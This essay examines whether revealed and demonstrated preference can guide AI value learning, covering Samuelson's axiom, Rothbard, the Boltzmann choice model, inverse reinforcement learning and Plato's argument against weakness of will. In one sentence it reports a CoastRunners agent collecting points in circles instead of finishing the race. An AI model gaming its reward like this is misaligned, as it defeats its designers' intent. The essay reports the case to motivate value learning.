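# Revealed and Demonstrated Preference as a Guide to Human Values: Weakness of Will, the Origins of Preference, and Value Learning

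## From choices to values: the inference and its parts

Economists, philosophers and designers of artificial intelligence (AI) often try to learn what people value by watching what they choose. The economist Paul Samuelson applied this idea to long series of choices and called it revealed preference, while Murray Rothbard applied it to single acts and called it demonstrated preference. AI researchers took it up because a machine that acts on someone's behalf needs information about what that person cares about, and behaviour is a plentiful source. How far choices can reveal what people value is disputed.

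A woman installs a website blocker one morning to keep herself off social media that evening. That night she switches it off and scrolls until late. Nobody forced her to do either, so what do the two choices show about what she values?

Her two choices have several possible explanations. She may care more about sleep than about the feed, and have given in. She may like the feed more than she admits, so that the blocker reflected the person she would like to be. Or she may have changed her mind over the course of a bad day. Someone who saw only the two acts could not tell which explanation is right, and neither could an AI assistant with a log of her clicks. If the assistant infers her values from what she did at night, it will bring her the feed, but if it relies on what she did in the morning, it will refuse to unlock the site, and she may have good reason to be annoyed.

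### Preference and value

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a subjective comparative evaluation. "She prefers scrolling to sleeping" therefore states a preference, but "she likes scrolling" does not, because it makes no comparison. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the word is still ambiguous, since it can mean a disposition to choose one option, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. At midnight the woman is disposed to choose scrolling. She may or may not enjoy it more than sleep, and judging by how she sees it in the morning, she seems to think sleep is better.

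Here, a value is what a person would, on reflection, hold to be worth having or doing. Some philosophers instead use the word for facts about what is good or bad. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) describes that usage, but the definition here leaves open whether such facts exist. Values have content that preferences lack. Someone who knows that the woman cares about her health can guess what she would want in a situation she has never faced. Knowing only that she ranks A over B is little help in making such a guess, which is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept.

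### Three claims that people run together

A person who says that choices reveal what someone wants may be making a claim about what preferences are, how to discover them, or what to do with them.

The definition claim is that preference is nothing more than choice. On this view, saying that the woman prefers the feed to sleep means only that she picks the feed when sleep is available, and there is no further fact that her behaviour could misrepresent. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against this view and separates it from a rule of method often held alongside it, that economists should admit no evidence except choices. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, defends the definition claim, upholding an essentially behavioural reading of preference.

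The evidence claim is weaker. It treats choice as a sign of preference, and signs can mislead. How much an observer can learn from a choice depends on what else they know. In an example Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who doesn't know about the mistake will conclude that Sam loves wasabi, but one who does will learn something about Sam's taste for avocado. People also reveal preferences only about choices they actually face, and Gabriel observes that rare situations such as emergencies, where a good inference could matter most, leave little behaviour to learn from.

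The target claim is that satisfying the preferences found this way is the right aim for a government weighing policies or a machine serving its user. Behavioural data alone cannot establish this, because it is a claim about what ought to happen. Gabriel lists six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, their revealed preferences, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, or values in the moral sense. He doubts that revealed preferences carry much authority of their own.

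Well-known proposals combine the claims without distinguishing them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell offers three principles for building beneficial machines. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, which is the target claim. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which is the evidence claim. Russell's principles do not need the definition claim and are hard to reconcile with it. If preference were nothing more than behaviour, a machine that had seen the behaviour would have little left to be uncertain about except what people will do next.

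An objection to one of the claims need not apply to the others. Sam chose a spoonful of wasabi and would not do so again, which counts against equating preference with choice. The example does not refute the claim that choices are evidence of preference. It only shows that the observer needs to find out what Sam believed.

A dispute in welfare economics separates the question of what welfare is from the question of whether preferences are evidence of it. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that a person's welfare, meaning how well life goes for that person, consists in getting what they prefer. People care about things other than their own interests, and false beliefs lead them to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman and McPherson still accept preferences as evidence of welfare when people are attending to their own interests and judge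 them reasonably well. Sarch (2015) replies that they have not yet shown self-interested preferences to be reliable enough evidence. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* contrasts this evidential view with theories on which welfare consists in satisfying preferences. A person could accept an informed-preference theory and still doubt that midnight clicks reveal anyone's informed preferences.

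Their quarrel also shows that the inference from the woman's clicks to her good has two steps. The first goes from her choices to her preferences, and the second from her preferences to what is good for her or what she values. Either step can fail on its own. An observer might correctly identify a preference that is a poor guide to her values, or misread one that would have been an excellent guide.

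### How a machine learns from choices

A machine needs preferences expressed as numbers, and a utility function does this by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure that gave rise to preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they later came to treat preference as the basic notion and utility as a numerical record of it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a record exists for any ranking that obeys certain axioms, such as the axiom that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

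A reward function does similar work inside reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as high a score as it can. The reward function supplies the score, R(s, a), for taking action a in situation s. The worth of a whole course of action is then the sum of the scores along the way:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a reward function of this form cannot easily express a desire such as keeping a promise, because each score depends only on the current situation. If the description of the woman's situation at midnight leaves out what she resolved that morning, the function cannot give scrolling a lower score for breaking that resolution.

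When programmers write a reward function by hand for a complicated aim, they tend to get it wrong. Gabriel gives the example of a system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. The alternative is value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value from evidence.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the form of value learning closest to revealed preference. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, while the inverse problem starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would account for it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two purposes that make very different demands. An engineer who wants a robot arm to copy an expert can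 use any reward function that produces good copying, even one unrelated to the expert's aims. But someone who wants to know what a person cares about needs a reward function that captures that person's real aims, and value learning depends on this second use.

Other systems learn from people's comparisons of AI outputs. A person sees two answers and marks the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that predicts which outputs people will favour, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out the general plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. They assume that for many tasks people can judge a result more easily than produce it. The best-known version is called reinforcement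 learning from human feedback. Marking an answer is more deliberate than scrolling at midnight, but it is still a choice, and developers still have to decide what it is evidence of.

Whichever kind of choice it learns from, the system needs an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. Skalse and Abate call this a behavioural model. The crudest would be that people always pick the best option, but then a single slip would contradict the model. The usual remedy in AI research is the Boltzmann choice model, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics and holds that people choose better options exponentially more often, with random error:

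P(c) ∝ exp(β·U(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, U(c) is the utility of that choice (its expected utility, if the outcome is uncertain), and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the options gives the probability. The number β measures how closely choice follows utility. The person chooses almost at random when β is near zero, so the choices carry almost no information, and nearly always takes the best option when β is very large. If two options differ in utility by one unit, the person picks the better one about 52 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, about 73 per cent at β = 1, and more than 99 per cent at β = 5.

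The formula predicts choices from utilities, and a value learner uses it in reverse to find the utilities that would make the observed choices probable. The model thus allows for occasional mistakes, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that researchers have extended it from actions to direct comparisons and spoken language. But it treats every mistake as noise. For any β above zero, the model implies that the option a person picks most often from a given set is the one with the highest utility. If the woman unlocks the site on most nights, a system that relies on this model will infer that, at that hour, scrolling is worth more to her than sleep.

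### Two objections and the evidence that bears on them

Some philosophers hold that people freely and intentionally act against their own better judgement, which they call weakness of will or akrasia. If the woman does so at midnight, her choice shows what moved her, but anyone who reads it as her judgement of what is best will be wrong.

The other objection applies even when an observer has read a person's preferences correctly. Those preferences may come from addiction, manipulation or long adjustment to having little, and satisfying them may harm the person. A system that treats all preferences alike may therefore be serving the wrong ones.

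Weakness of will bears mainly on the evidence claim, and the origins of preference mainly on the target claim, though each also has some bearing on the other claim. Different kinds of evidence are relevant to both topics. Whether anyone can act against their own better judgement depends partly on what it is to judge and to want, which only philosophical argument can settle. Philosophical argument can also address which preferences deserve weight, but it cannot establish how often people act weakly or how badly a machine would go wrong by ignoring that possibility.

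Mathematical results show what an observer could recover from unlimited data on a person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate distinguish two problems. Different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour, and then observing more of that behaviour will never tell them apart. The behavioural model may also be false of the person, and then the inference may go wrong even with perfect data. A proof about a behavioural model covers every algorithm that relies on the model, including future ones, but it can't establish whether the woman fits the model.

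Experiments and field studies can measure how often people depart from their own plans, whether they expect to, and whether they will pay for a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalises their own later choices. But counting these departures does not show which of two conflicting choices was the mistake. To judge that, an investigator needs a normative assumption about which behaviour counts as error, which cannot be inferred from the behaviour alone.

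Researchers can avoid this difficulty when they test learning systems by simulating the chooser. They program it with a reward function and a flaw, let the system watch it choose, and compare what the system infers with what they programmed. They can do this because they already know the correct answer, which nobody knows for the woman with the blocker. But a simulated chooser errs only in the ways its makers thought of.

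## Arguments over whether preference can be defined by choice

Economists who replaced amounts of pleasure with rankings still relied on something an observer cannot see. According to Beck, Samuelson tried in his 1938 paper to rebuild the theory of demand from assumptions about purchases alone. If he succeeded, economists could treat "she prefers cake" as shorthand for a pattern in what she buys, and a working theory would support the claim that preference can be defined by choice.

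### Samuelson's axiom and two shopping trips

Economists now call Samuelson's restriction the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a shopper buys bundle x at a time when she could have afforded a different bundle y. She satisfies the axiom if she never buys y at a time when she could afford x. Let p stand for the prices when she bought x, q for the prices when she bought y, and p·x for the cost of x at prices p. Then:

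if p·x ≥ p·y, then q·x > q·y

A shopper with 10 to spend breaks the axiom on these two trips:

| Trip | Price of tea | Price of cake | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 tea, 4 cake | 10 | 8 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 4 tea, 2 cake | 10 | 8 |

She turned down the tea-heavy bundle on the first trip and the cake-heavy bundle on the second, although in each case the bundle she turned down would have left her with 2 in change. If she always prefers more tea or cake to less, no utility function fits both purchases, because it would have to score the cake-heavy bundle above the tea-heavy one to account for the first trip and below it to account for the second. If she had bought 2 tea and 6 cake on the second trip instead, there would be no conflict, because that bundle would have cost 14 at the first trip's prices, more than she had to spend.

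The weak axiom compares bundles two at a time, so a shopper can satisfy it while choosing in a circle, A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker published a stronger axiom that rules out such circles. He showed that anyone who obeys it buys as though she were maximising a utility function, so for the analysis of demand it makes no difference whether economists start from preferences or from purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build the function from a finite list of purchases. His theorem gives the conditions under which a set of data is consistent with utility maximisation, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand still start from it in their survey of recent work, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*.

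All of this applies to the shopper only if one ordering lay behind both purchases and did not change between the trips.

### Consistency and constancy

Rothbard denied that economists could assume a person's preferences stay constant over time. He belonged to the branch of the Austrian school that followed Ludwig von Mises in deducing economic laws from the fact that people act for purposes. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (Rothbard, 1956) argues that an actual choice demonstrates what the person ranked highest at the moment of choosing. A man who spends an hour at a concert instead of a film ranked the concert higher, and a man who pays five dollars for a shirt preferred it to anything else he could have done with the money. Neither choice shows how the man will rank the same things tomorrow.

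Rothbard accused Samuelson's followers of confusing consistency with constancy. A person is consistent if her ranking contains no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. She is constant if her ranking stays the same over time. Rothbard allowed that one might call inconsistency irrational, but he saw nothing irrational in a change of tastes.

Rothbard would therefore find nothing puzzling in the shopper's choices of tea and cake. On his principle, she ranked the cake-heavy bundle higher on the first trip and the tea-heavy bundle higher on the second, so her tastes must have changed in between. She cannot have made a mistake on either trip, because each purchase demonstrates what she ranked highest when she made it. Observing more trips could not show that she was inconsistent either. An observer would need several choices to find that she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A,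 and because those choices happen at different times, Rothbard can always attribute the cycle to changing tastes.

Some economists think spending data can do better than this. *How revealing revealed preference*, a lecture from the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, addresses the complaint that when people fail Samuelson's kind of test, the failure does not show what sort of irrationality was at work or in which direction tastes were changing. The lecturer considers the complaint out of date because newer methods combine a powerful test of rationality with a description of changing tastes. Such a description can show how a shopper's tastes changed if they did change, but an investigator needs evidence beyond her purchase records to establish that they changed and that she hadn't simply misread the prices.

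Rothbard did not need to assume that preferences stay constant, because he wanted laws that hold for any ranking and was not trying to forecast anyone's next purchase. A value learner does need to forecast. Engineers who use inverse reinforcement learning normally fit one reward function to a whole record of behaviour, which repeats Samuelson's assumption that preferences are constant. Without that assumption, a log of three hundred nights on which the woman from the first section unlocked her feed implies nothing about tonight. Rothbard writes that there is no reason whatever to assume constancy, which seems too strong. If someone has bought the same tea every week for ten years, that is a reason to expect her to buy it next week, though it is an inductive reason of the kind that Rothbard excludes from economic theory.

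A learner could make a weaker assumption, such as that tastes change according to rules. The LessWrong post *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the examples of preferring apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends, or wanting oranges only after a week of apples. It treats such cases as a practical reason to assess preferences over a period, and adds that a person may be wrong today about what she will want tomorrow. But the learner must then assume that the rule stays constant, and many rules fit a short record of choices. The shopper's two trips fit both a rule of favouring the more expensive good and a rule of alternating between the two. If tea is more expensive on her third trip, a learner that has settled on the price rule will predict that she buys mostly tea, while one that has settled on alternation will predict mostly cake.

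If each trip is treated as a choice between the same two bundles, a learner using the Boltzmann model would infer from the same receipts that she is indifferent and that chance decided both purchases. She picked each bundle once, and equal utilities make that record most probable. The economists Charles Kennedy and Vivian Walsh made much the same proposal in Rothbard's day, saying that a man reveals indifference if, when asked to choose repeatedly, he picks A half the time and B half the time. In the next part of his essay, *III. Utility Theory*, Rothbard objects that they too assume an unchanging ranking. He also holds that no action can demonstrate indifference, because to act is to take one thing in preference to another.

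Rothbard also rejects questionnaires that ask people to compare abstract bundles of goods. He argues that they rest on the same assumption that preferences stay constant, that people value things differently when they talk from when they choose, and that people may lie. He credits Samuelson with agreeing on this point. The objection would also apply to much of the data that AI developers collect. A paid rater who marks one of two answers to a stranger's question as better will use neither answer. By Rothbard's standard, she has demonstrated only that she preferred marking that answer to whatever else she could have done just then. This doesn't show which answer she would want if the question were her own.

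### The charge of tautology

The American economist Irving Fisher summed up the idea behind demonstrated preference as "Each individual acts as he desires." Alan Sweezy objected in 1934 that, unless Fisher meant this as a testable claim of psychology, it means only that "each individual acts as he acts". The desire is supposed to explain the action, but the action is the only evidence economists have of the desire. Samuelson later sided with Sweezy.

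Rothbard replies that the sentence has content because people have purposes, while other things that move, such as stones and planets, do not. Calling a piece of behaviour an action already attributes a purpose to it. An observer can therefore know that some desire lies behind an action before knowing which one, and can then examine the action to find out.

This does save Fisher's sentence from meaning only that people act as they act, since it tells us that reaching for the phone at midnight, unlike a sneeze, has an aim. But demonstrated preference also requires that the person got what she ranked highest, and the woman who switched off her website blocker could have ranked either the feed or a night's sleep highest. If "ranked highest" means only "the one she acted on", the principle cannot be false, and an observer learns nothing from it about what she thought best. If it means "the one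 she judged best", the principle could be false, and the fact that actions have purposes does not establish it. A similar choice between meanings arises for R. M. Hare's view that people's conduct reveals their moral principles.

Some of Rothbard's other remarks suggest the reading on which the principle cannot fail. In *III. Utility Theory* he writes that it does not matter to economics whether a man chooses A because he strongly prefers it or because he tossed a coin. He adds that someone faced with two equally attractive things can establish a preference by flipping a coin, but a preference established that way is poor evidence of what anyone values. Mises went further, calling scales of value "nothing but an instrument for the interpretation of a man's acting" (quoted in Megger 2024, *Demonstrated preference in the Austrian economic analysis*). Rothbard would not count any of this against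 himself, because he leaves the content of people's ends to psychology, but a value learner is trying to find out that content.

Megger asks whether the principle of demonstrated preference could help anyone interpret what particular people do. He imagines an onlooker who has never heard of Christianity watching a man at a baptism pour water on a child's head and make a sign on its brow. The onlooker cannot tell from the movements alone what the priest and the parents are trying to achieve, because he would need to know what they believe. Megger concludes that the principle adds nothing to the ordinary ways we understand other people, and that if Austrians treat it as pure theory instead, it has no direct empirical consequences. On either reading, a machine could not use the principle to work out what a user wanted from a log of clicks.

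### Preferences that people never act on

Caplan (1999), in *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations*, argues that people have many preferences they do not act on, and some they could not act on. He wants ice cream at this instant, but if he buys some in ten minutes, he will reveal only that he wanted it at that later time. In a perfectly competitive market, he can show what he would buy only at the going price. He picks a green sweater over a blue one, although he would have been content to flip a coin. He knows these things by introspection, and he thinks Mises and Rothbard cannot consistently reject this evidence, because they themselves criticise behaviourists who would watch the rush-hour crowd at Grand Central Station and report only that people hurry back and forth at certain times of day.

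Rothbard refused to count the envy of a bystander who resents other people's trades, because even a pamphlet denouncing the trades might be a joke or a deliberate lie. Caplan replies that, by the same standard, a signature on a contract also proves little, since the two parties may have wanted only to write their names, perhaps to improve their penmanship.

Walter Block answered Caplan the same year, and Megger reproduces the core of his answer. Block says that wishing for ice cream is not a preference in the technical sense, because economists reserve the word for rankings on which people act. He also asks how an economist could know that Caplan's wishes exist. Megger finds this unconvincing, because nobody but the person acting knows a demonstrated preference with certainty either. He grants that an observer has much better grounds for attributing a preference once someone has acted on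 it, but this is a difference of degree and doesn't justify treating unacted preferences as nonexistent.

Robert Nozick raised a problem in 1977 that does not depend on introspection. Economists of all schools define the cost of an action as the best alternative the person gave up. Suppose the concert-goer could also have seen a film or stayed at home. Going to the concert shows that he ranked it first, but not which of the other two he ranked second, so it does not show what the concert cost him. Austrian economists need that ranking too, but they cannot derive it from their own principle. Michal Kvasnička makes a related point about harm. If a man stands still while a thief takes his wallet, he has not acted, so by Rothbard's principle he has not demonstrated a preference for keeping it.

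Megger himself ends with a modest version of the doctrine, that only demonstrated preferences affect the economy. This is hard to dispute, since a wish nobody acts on does not change prices. But it is no reason for a machine meant to serve someone to disregard things she wants and has not yet had a chance to pursue.

### Belief, commitment and the description of options

Daniel Hausman's objection to the definition claim is that a person's choice depends on what she believes as well as on what she prefers. Sam and the wasabi were a case of plain error, but doubt has the same effect. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, considers someone who must choose between a banana and an apple that might be made of wax. Say that she gives an apple a utility of 1, a banana 0.6 and a wax apple 0, and that she thinks the apple is real with probability r. Taking it then has an expected utility of

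r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0 = r

and so she will take the banana whenever r is below 0.6. An observer who sees her do so cannot tell whether she likes bananas better or likes apples better and distrusts the fruit bowl. If the observer knew her beliefs, the choice would be informative about her tastes, and if he knew her tastes, it would be informative about her beliefs. He cannot get both from the choice. For this reason, as Beck notes, a behaviourist can't rescue the definition claim by defining belief through behaviour too.

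In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen objected that choices don't show whether a person acts from sympathy or commitment. If a woman helps a stranger in pain partly because the sight upsets her and she will feel better for helping, she acts from sympathy. If she helps because she thinks it right, and expects to end up worse off than if she had walked on, she acts from commitment. Someone watching sees the same help in both cases. Sen complained that economists use a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices, and he saw no reason to expect one ordering to serve for all of these.

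Hausman accounts for commitment by defining "preference" as a person's ranking after she has considered everything, including morality. On this definition, the committed helper does follow her preference. Beck observes that it also means a person with true beliefs can hardly choose against her preferences. Sen's cases still count against inferring welfare from choices, but they are much less of a problem for someone trying to infer values. What a person will do against her own interest may be among the better evidence of what she thinks is worth doing, provided that the observer can find out why she did it.

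Defining preference by choice also depends on how the options are described. Schwarz gives the example of a guest who takes an apple and leaves a banana. The guest may prefer apples, but he may also have wanted to leave the banana for Schwarz, or like to take whatever is on the left, or prefer apples on Monday afternoons in Paris. An observer who wants to avoid prejudging what people care about has to describe each option in full detail. But then no option ever occurs twice, so there is no pattern from which to reconstruct a preference ordering. Economists usually avoid the problem by stipulating that people care only about bundles of goods. Schwarz thinks this often misrepresents people's values, and he knows of no good solution.

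The weak axiom has the same problem. The shopper contradicted herself only if "4 tea and 2 cake" counts as the same option on both trips. If the bundle she bought on the second trip is instead described as "mostly tea, on a day when tea was a treat", she never turned it down, because tea was cheap on the first trip. Calling her inconsistent therefore depends on the observer's judgement about what she may reasonably care about.

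### Recent defences of the definition claim

Thoma concedes that economists have to say something about people's minds to describe their options, which she calls a limited mentalism, but she maintains that they can still treat preference as a pattern in behaviour. Beck sets out Thoma's two rules for describing options. The description should fit the agent's own beliefs about what she can do and what would result, provided those beliefs are consistent with one another. It should also include any feature that makes a difference, meaning that she would choose differently in some situations if she thought it were absent.

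Schwarz gives a counterexample to the rule about beliefs. Suppose you know that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but you are wrong about which is which, and you take the petrol. The description "a cup of water or a cup of petrol" fits your beliefs about what is on offer, yet it would be absurd to conclude that you prefer petrol. Beck criticises the rule about features that make a difference. The obvious explanation for why a feature makes a difference to someone's choice is that her preferences are sensitive to it. If so, an economist who follows Thoma's rule is still collecting information about what motivates people, only under another name. I find no sign that this makes the rule useless in practice.

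An economist can change what people believe about a feature and see whether they choose differently, without any theory of why they do. If Beck's argument is right, however, the economist cannot claim to have excluded motives.

Thoma also argues from the example of an agent who drinks coffee on an ordinary day because she likes the taste, and tea on the day of an important meeting because she wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ordering, an economist has to include every circumstance that matters in the description of the options, so that the agent prefers coffee when there is no meeting to tea when there is no meeting. Thoma doubts that the agent ever thinks anything so detailed, and infers that preferences in economics are not mental states. Beck replies that a mental state need not be conscious, and that the preference could be whatever mechanism in her produces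 coffee on one kind of day and tea on the other.

He then supposes that an economist has observed her only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits her choices on those days perfectly, but it misdescribes the mechanism behind them and will predict the wrong drink on the morning of her next meeting. A machine that makes her drinks has to get that morning right too, so it needs more than a correct summary of her past choices.

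Christopher Clarke defends the definition claim by treating "preference" as a technical term. On his view, to say that someone prefers falafel to kebab is to say that she would choose falafel in certain circumstances, which can include her believing that it is falafel. Francesco Guala answers that behaviourists who say this have brought back the psychological concepts they set out to eliminate. Beck agrees, and uses Guala's example of Tony and Vince, who both refuse to contribute to their neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony believes that nobody else will give, and regrets that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. They behave the same way, but Tony's regret is good evidence that he would contribute if others did. Someone who thinks preferences are only patterns of choice has trouble explaining why a feeling should be evidence of a preference.

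Another objection is that a preference can't cause a choice if it is defined as that choice. If preferring the vegetarian dish is nothing more than choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds that behaviourists should reject the view of explanation this objection assumes. They should hold instead that a theory explains by bringing many different facts under a few patterns, which a preference ordering can do for a person's choices.

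Other defenders keep to causal explanation and appeal to interventions, holding that one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. Beck applies this test to someone who picks coffee over tea and also picks a coin-toss chance of coffee over the same chance of tea. If an intervention made her hand land on the tea but left everything in her that produces her choices unchanged, there would be no reason to expect her to choose differently between the gambles. Changing both choices would require altering whatever produces them, which Beck takes to be what economists mean by a preference when they cite it as a cause.

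Vredenburgh's *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2024) gives a more direct answer, which Beck's paper does not discuss. She gives conditions under which behavioural preferences explain choices well. One is that different psychological mechanisms produce the same disposition to choose, though she offers this part of the defence only to readers who already accept that a general property can explain better than the particular mechanisms that realise it. The other conditions are that nobody can separate the agent's own preferences from the surroundings that produce the behaviour, and that the surroundings are a significant cause of it.

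These conditions may well justify the practice of economists who want to explain sales figures, but they give little support to someone trying to learn values from choices. If many different states of mind lead to the same choice, the choice does not show which of them a person is in. And if an app's design is much of the reason people keep scrolling, their behavioural preference for scrolling reflects the app as much as it reflects them.

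Defenders of the definition can accept this, because the version Beck attacks covers only the word "preference" as economists use it in their models. An economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean something about her own mind. So even if the defence succeeded, it would not show that people's choices are the same thing as their ordinary preferences, let alone their values.

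### Options that were never on offer

People reveal preferences only about the choices they face, so economists have to extrapolate to the rest. Beck quotes a description of how they do this by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who also worked on welfare economics for people whose choices conflict. The economist assumes that the person's utility function belongs to some family of functions, uses the person's recorded choices to pick one, and then calculates which of the options not yet seen has the highest utility under that function.

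The answer depends heavily on the family of functions. Suppose the shopper had bought the cake-heavy bundle on both trips, and the shop now starts selling coffee. Every function that scores the cake-heavy bundle above the tea-heavy one fits her record, whether it ranks coffee highest or lowest. An economist who assumes that she values hot drinks alike will make a different prediction from one who assumes that she values caffeine. Neither economist learned that assumption from her choices, and more weeks of tea and cake purchases would not show which is right.

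A shop can stock coffee and wait for buyers, but some options are never available to an individual. Megger describes a community whose members would all rather breathe clean air, and would pay somewhat more to heat their houses without smoke. Each of them still burns rubbish, convinced that the neighbours will not stop and that trying to persuade them would not be worth it. By Rothbard's principle, they do not value clean air enough to pursue it. But each of them chose to burn rubbish among neighbours who were also burning it, and none of them could choose between a community with smoke and one without.

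## The Socratic argument that no one acts against their better judgement

The woman with the website blocker could have gone to bed. If she thought at midnight that sleep was better and scrolled anyway, she showed weakness of will, which Socrates thought impossible. He gives his reasons in Plato's *Protagoras* (1924, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation), where he questions Protagoras, a paid teacher (sophist) who claims to make his pupils good citizens. Socrates says most people think of knowledge as a kind of slave that passion, pleasure or fear can drag about. Protagoras agrees that most people are wrong about this, and Socrates sets out to convince them.

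### From "overcome by pleasure" to an error of measurement

The argument takes up a few pages, 351b to 358d in the numbering that scholars use for Plato. In outline it runs:

1. Most people believe that someone can know which action is best, be free to do it, and do something worse because pleasure overcomes him.
2. They call some pleasures bad, such as those of food, drink and sex, because of the disease and poverty that may follow. They call some painful things good, such as surgery and military service, because of the health or safety that may follow.
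3. When Socrates asks what makes those later results bad or good, they can mention only pain and pleasure. They are therefore committed to the view that pleasure is the good and pain is the bad.
4. If "pleasure" and "the good" name one thing, either can replace the other. "He does what is bad, knowing it to be bad, because pleasure overcomes him" becomes "He does what is bad, knowing it to be bad, because the good overcomes him."
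5. The good he gets must be smaller than the bad that comes with it, or he would have made no mistake. So "overcome by pleasure" means that he takes a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.
6. Nobody would make that exchange knowingly, so he must have misjudged the amounts.
7. The misjudgement comes from the power of appearance. Pleasures and pains look larger when they are near, as objects do.
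8. The cure is an art of measurement, which compares near and distant pleasures and pains at their true size.

Socrates imagines a rude listener who laughs at the new sentence in step 4. Putting in amounts makes it easier to see why the sentence is absurd. Suppose an hour of the feed would bring the woman 3 units of pleasure, and the sleep she loses would have brought her 5. If she knows both numbers and cares only about the total, "pleasure overcame me" can only mean that she gave up 5 units to get 3. She might object that the 3 come now and the 5 come tomorrow. Socrates expects this and answers that pleasures at different times differ only in how much pleasure they contain. Someone skilled at weighing would put near and remote pleasures on the same scales and choose whichever weighed more.

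His own explanation is that she has suffered an illusion. At midnight the feed is close and seems worth 6, so she chooses what looks like the larger good. She follows her judgement, which is mistaken at that moment. Plato has Socrates call this condition "ignorance in the highest degree" and define ignorance as having a false opinion about important matters. Socrates adds, teasingly, that people who blame pleasure for their failings save money by not sending their children to the sophists, but live worse as a result.

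### Which steps need hedonism

Hedonism here is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Steps 1 and 2 do not need it, since someone who thinks health matters for its own sake can agree that overeating is bad because of what it leads to. Hedonism enters at step 3, and the exchange of words in step 4 depends on it. It also provides the single scale on which step 5 compares the good with the bad. Socrates invites his opponents to name some other end, such as honour or knowledge, which would stop the argument at step 3. The illusion in step 7 doesn't depend on hedonism, since a person could overrate an honour that is close at hand just as easily as a pleasure.

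The people Socrates is arguing with don't think of themselves as hedonists. Storey (2018) argues in *Sex, Wealth, & Courage* that they value health, wealth and power as all-purpose means to a good life and have never asked what a good life consists of. When Socrates makes them ask, they have no answer except pleasure.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether Socrates himself accepts the hedonist premise. Mann and de Harven (2018), in *Pleasure, Pain, and the Unity of the Soul in Plato's Protagoras*, list scholars from Grote in 1865 to Moss in 2014 who think he does, and others from A. E. Taylor in 1926 to Shaw (2015) who think he does not. Vlastos is on both lists because he changed his mind between 1956 and 1969. Those who think Socrates is a hedonist doubt that he would argue for the unity of the virtues, a conclusion he holds dear, from premises he thinks false. Their opponents point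 out that he attacks hedonism in other dialogues. Zeyl (1980), in *Socrates and Hedonism*, concludes that the hedonist reading creates more problems than it solves, and Shaw argues that Plato puts hedonism at the centre of a set of popular mistakes about value.

Mann and de Harven also side with those who deny that Socrates himself accepts hedonism. They observe that hedonism appears late in the dialogue, without preparation, and that in this kind of exchange the questioner argues from whatever the answerer will grant. This reading seems to me the more natural one because the passage is full of conditionals. Socrates concludes that nobody does the worse thing knowingly "if the pleasant is good". If he has only borrowed that premise, the argument commits only those who accept hedonism to its conclusion.

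In *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good*, Pasnau (2021) argues that steps 4 to 6 need something stronger than hedonism. He imagines a nurse who offers a blood donor two needles that differ only in how much they hurt. Choosing the more painful one would be unintelligible. The Socratic argument works only if every choice looks like this to the person making it, as a choice between different amounts of one thing. A common unit of value is not enough. Pasnau notes that everything he bought in the previous year had a price in the same currency, yet he might still find shoes irresistible while knowing that they were worth less to him than other things he could have bought. Similarly, different pleasures can attract people in different ways, even if each is good only because it is pleasant.

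This matters for machines that learn values, because a utility function also puts everything on one scale. Giving the feed a 3 and sleep a 5 makes them comparable, but not as alike as the two needles. Representing a person's concerns on one scale therefore doesn't show that the person can't knowingly pick the option with the lower number.

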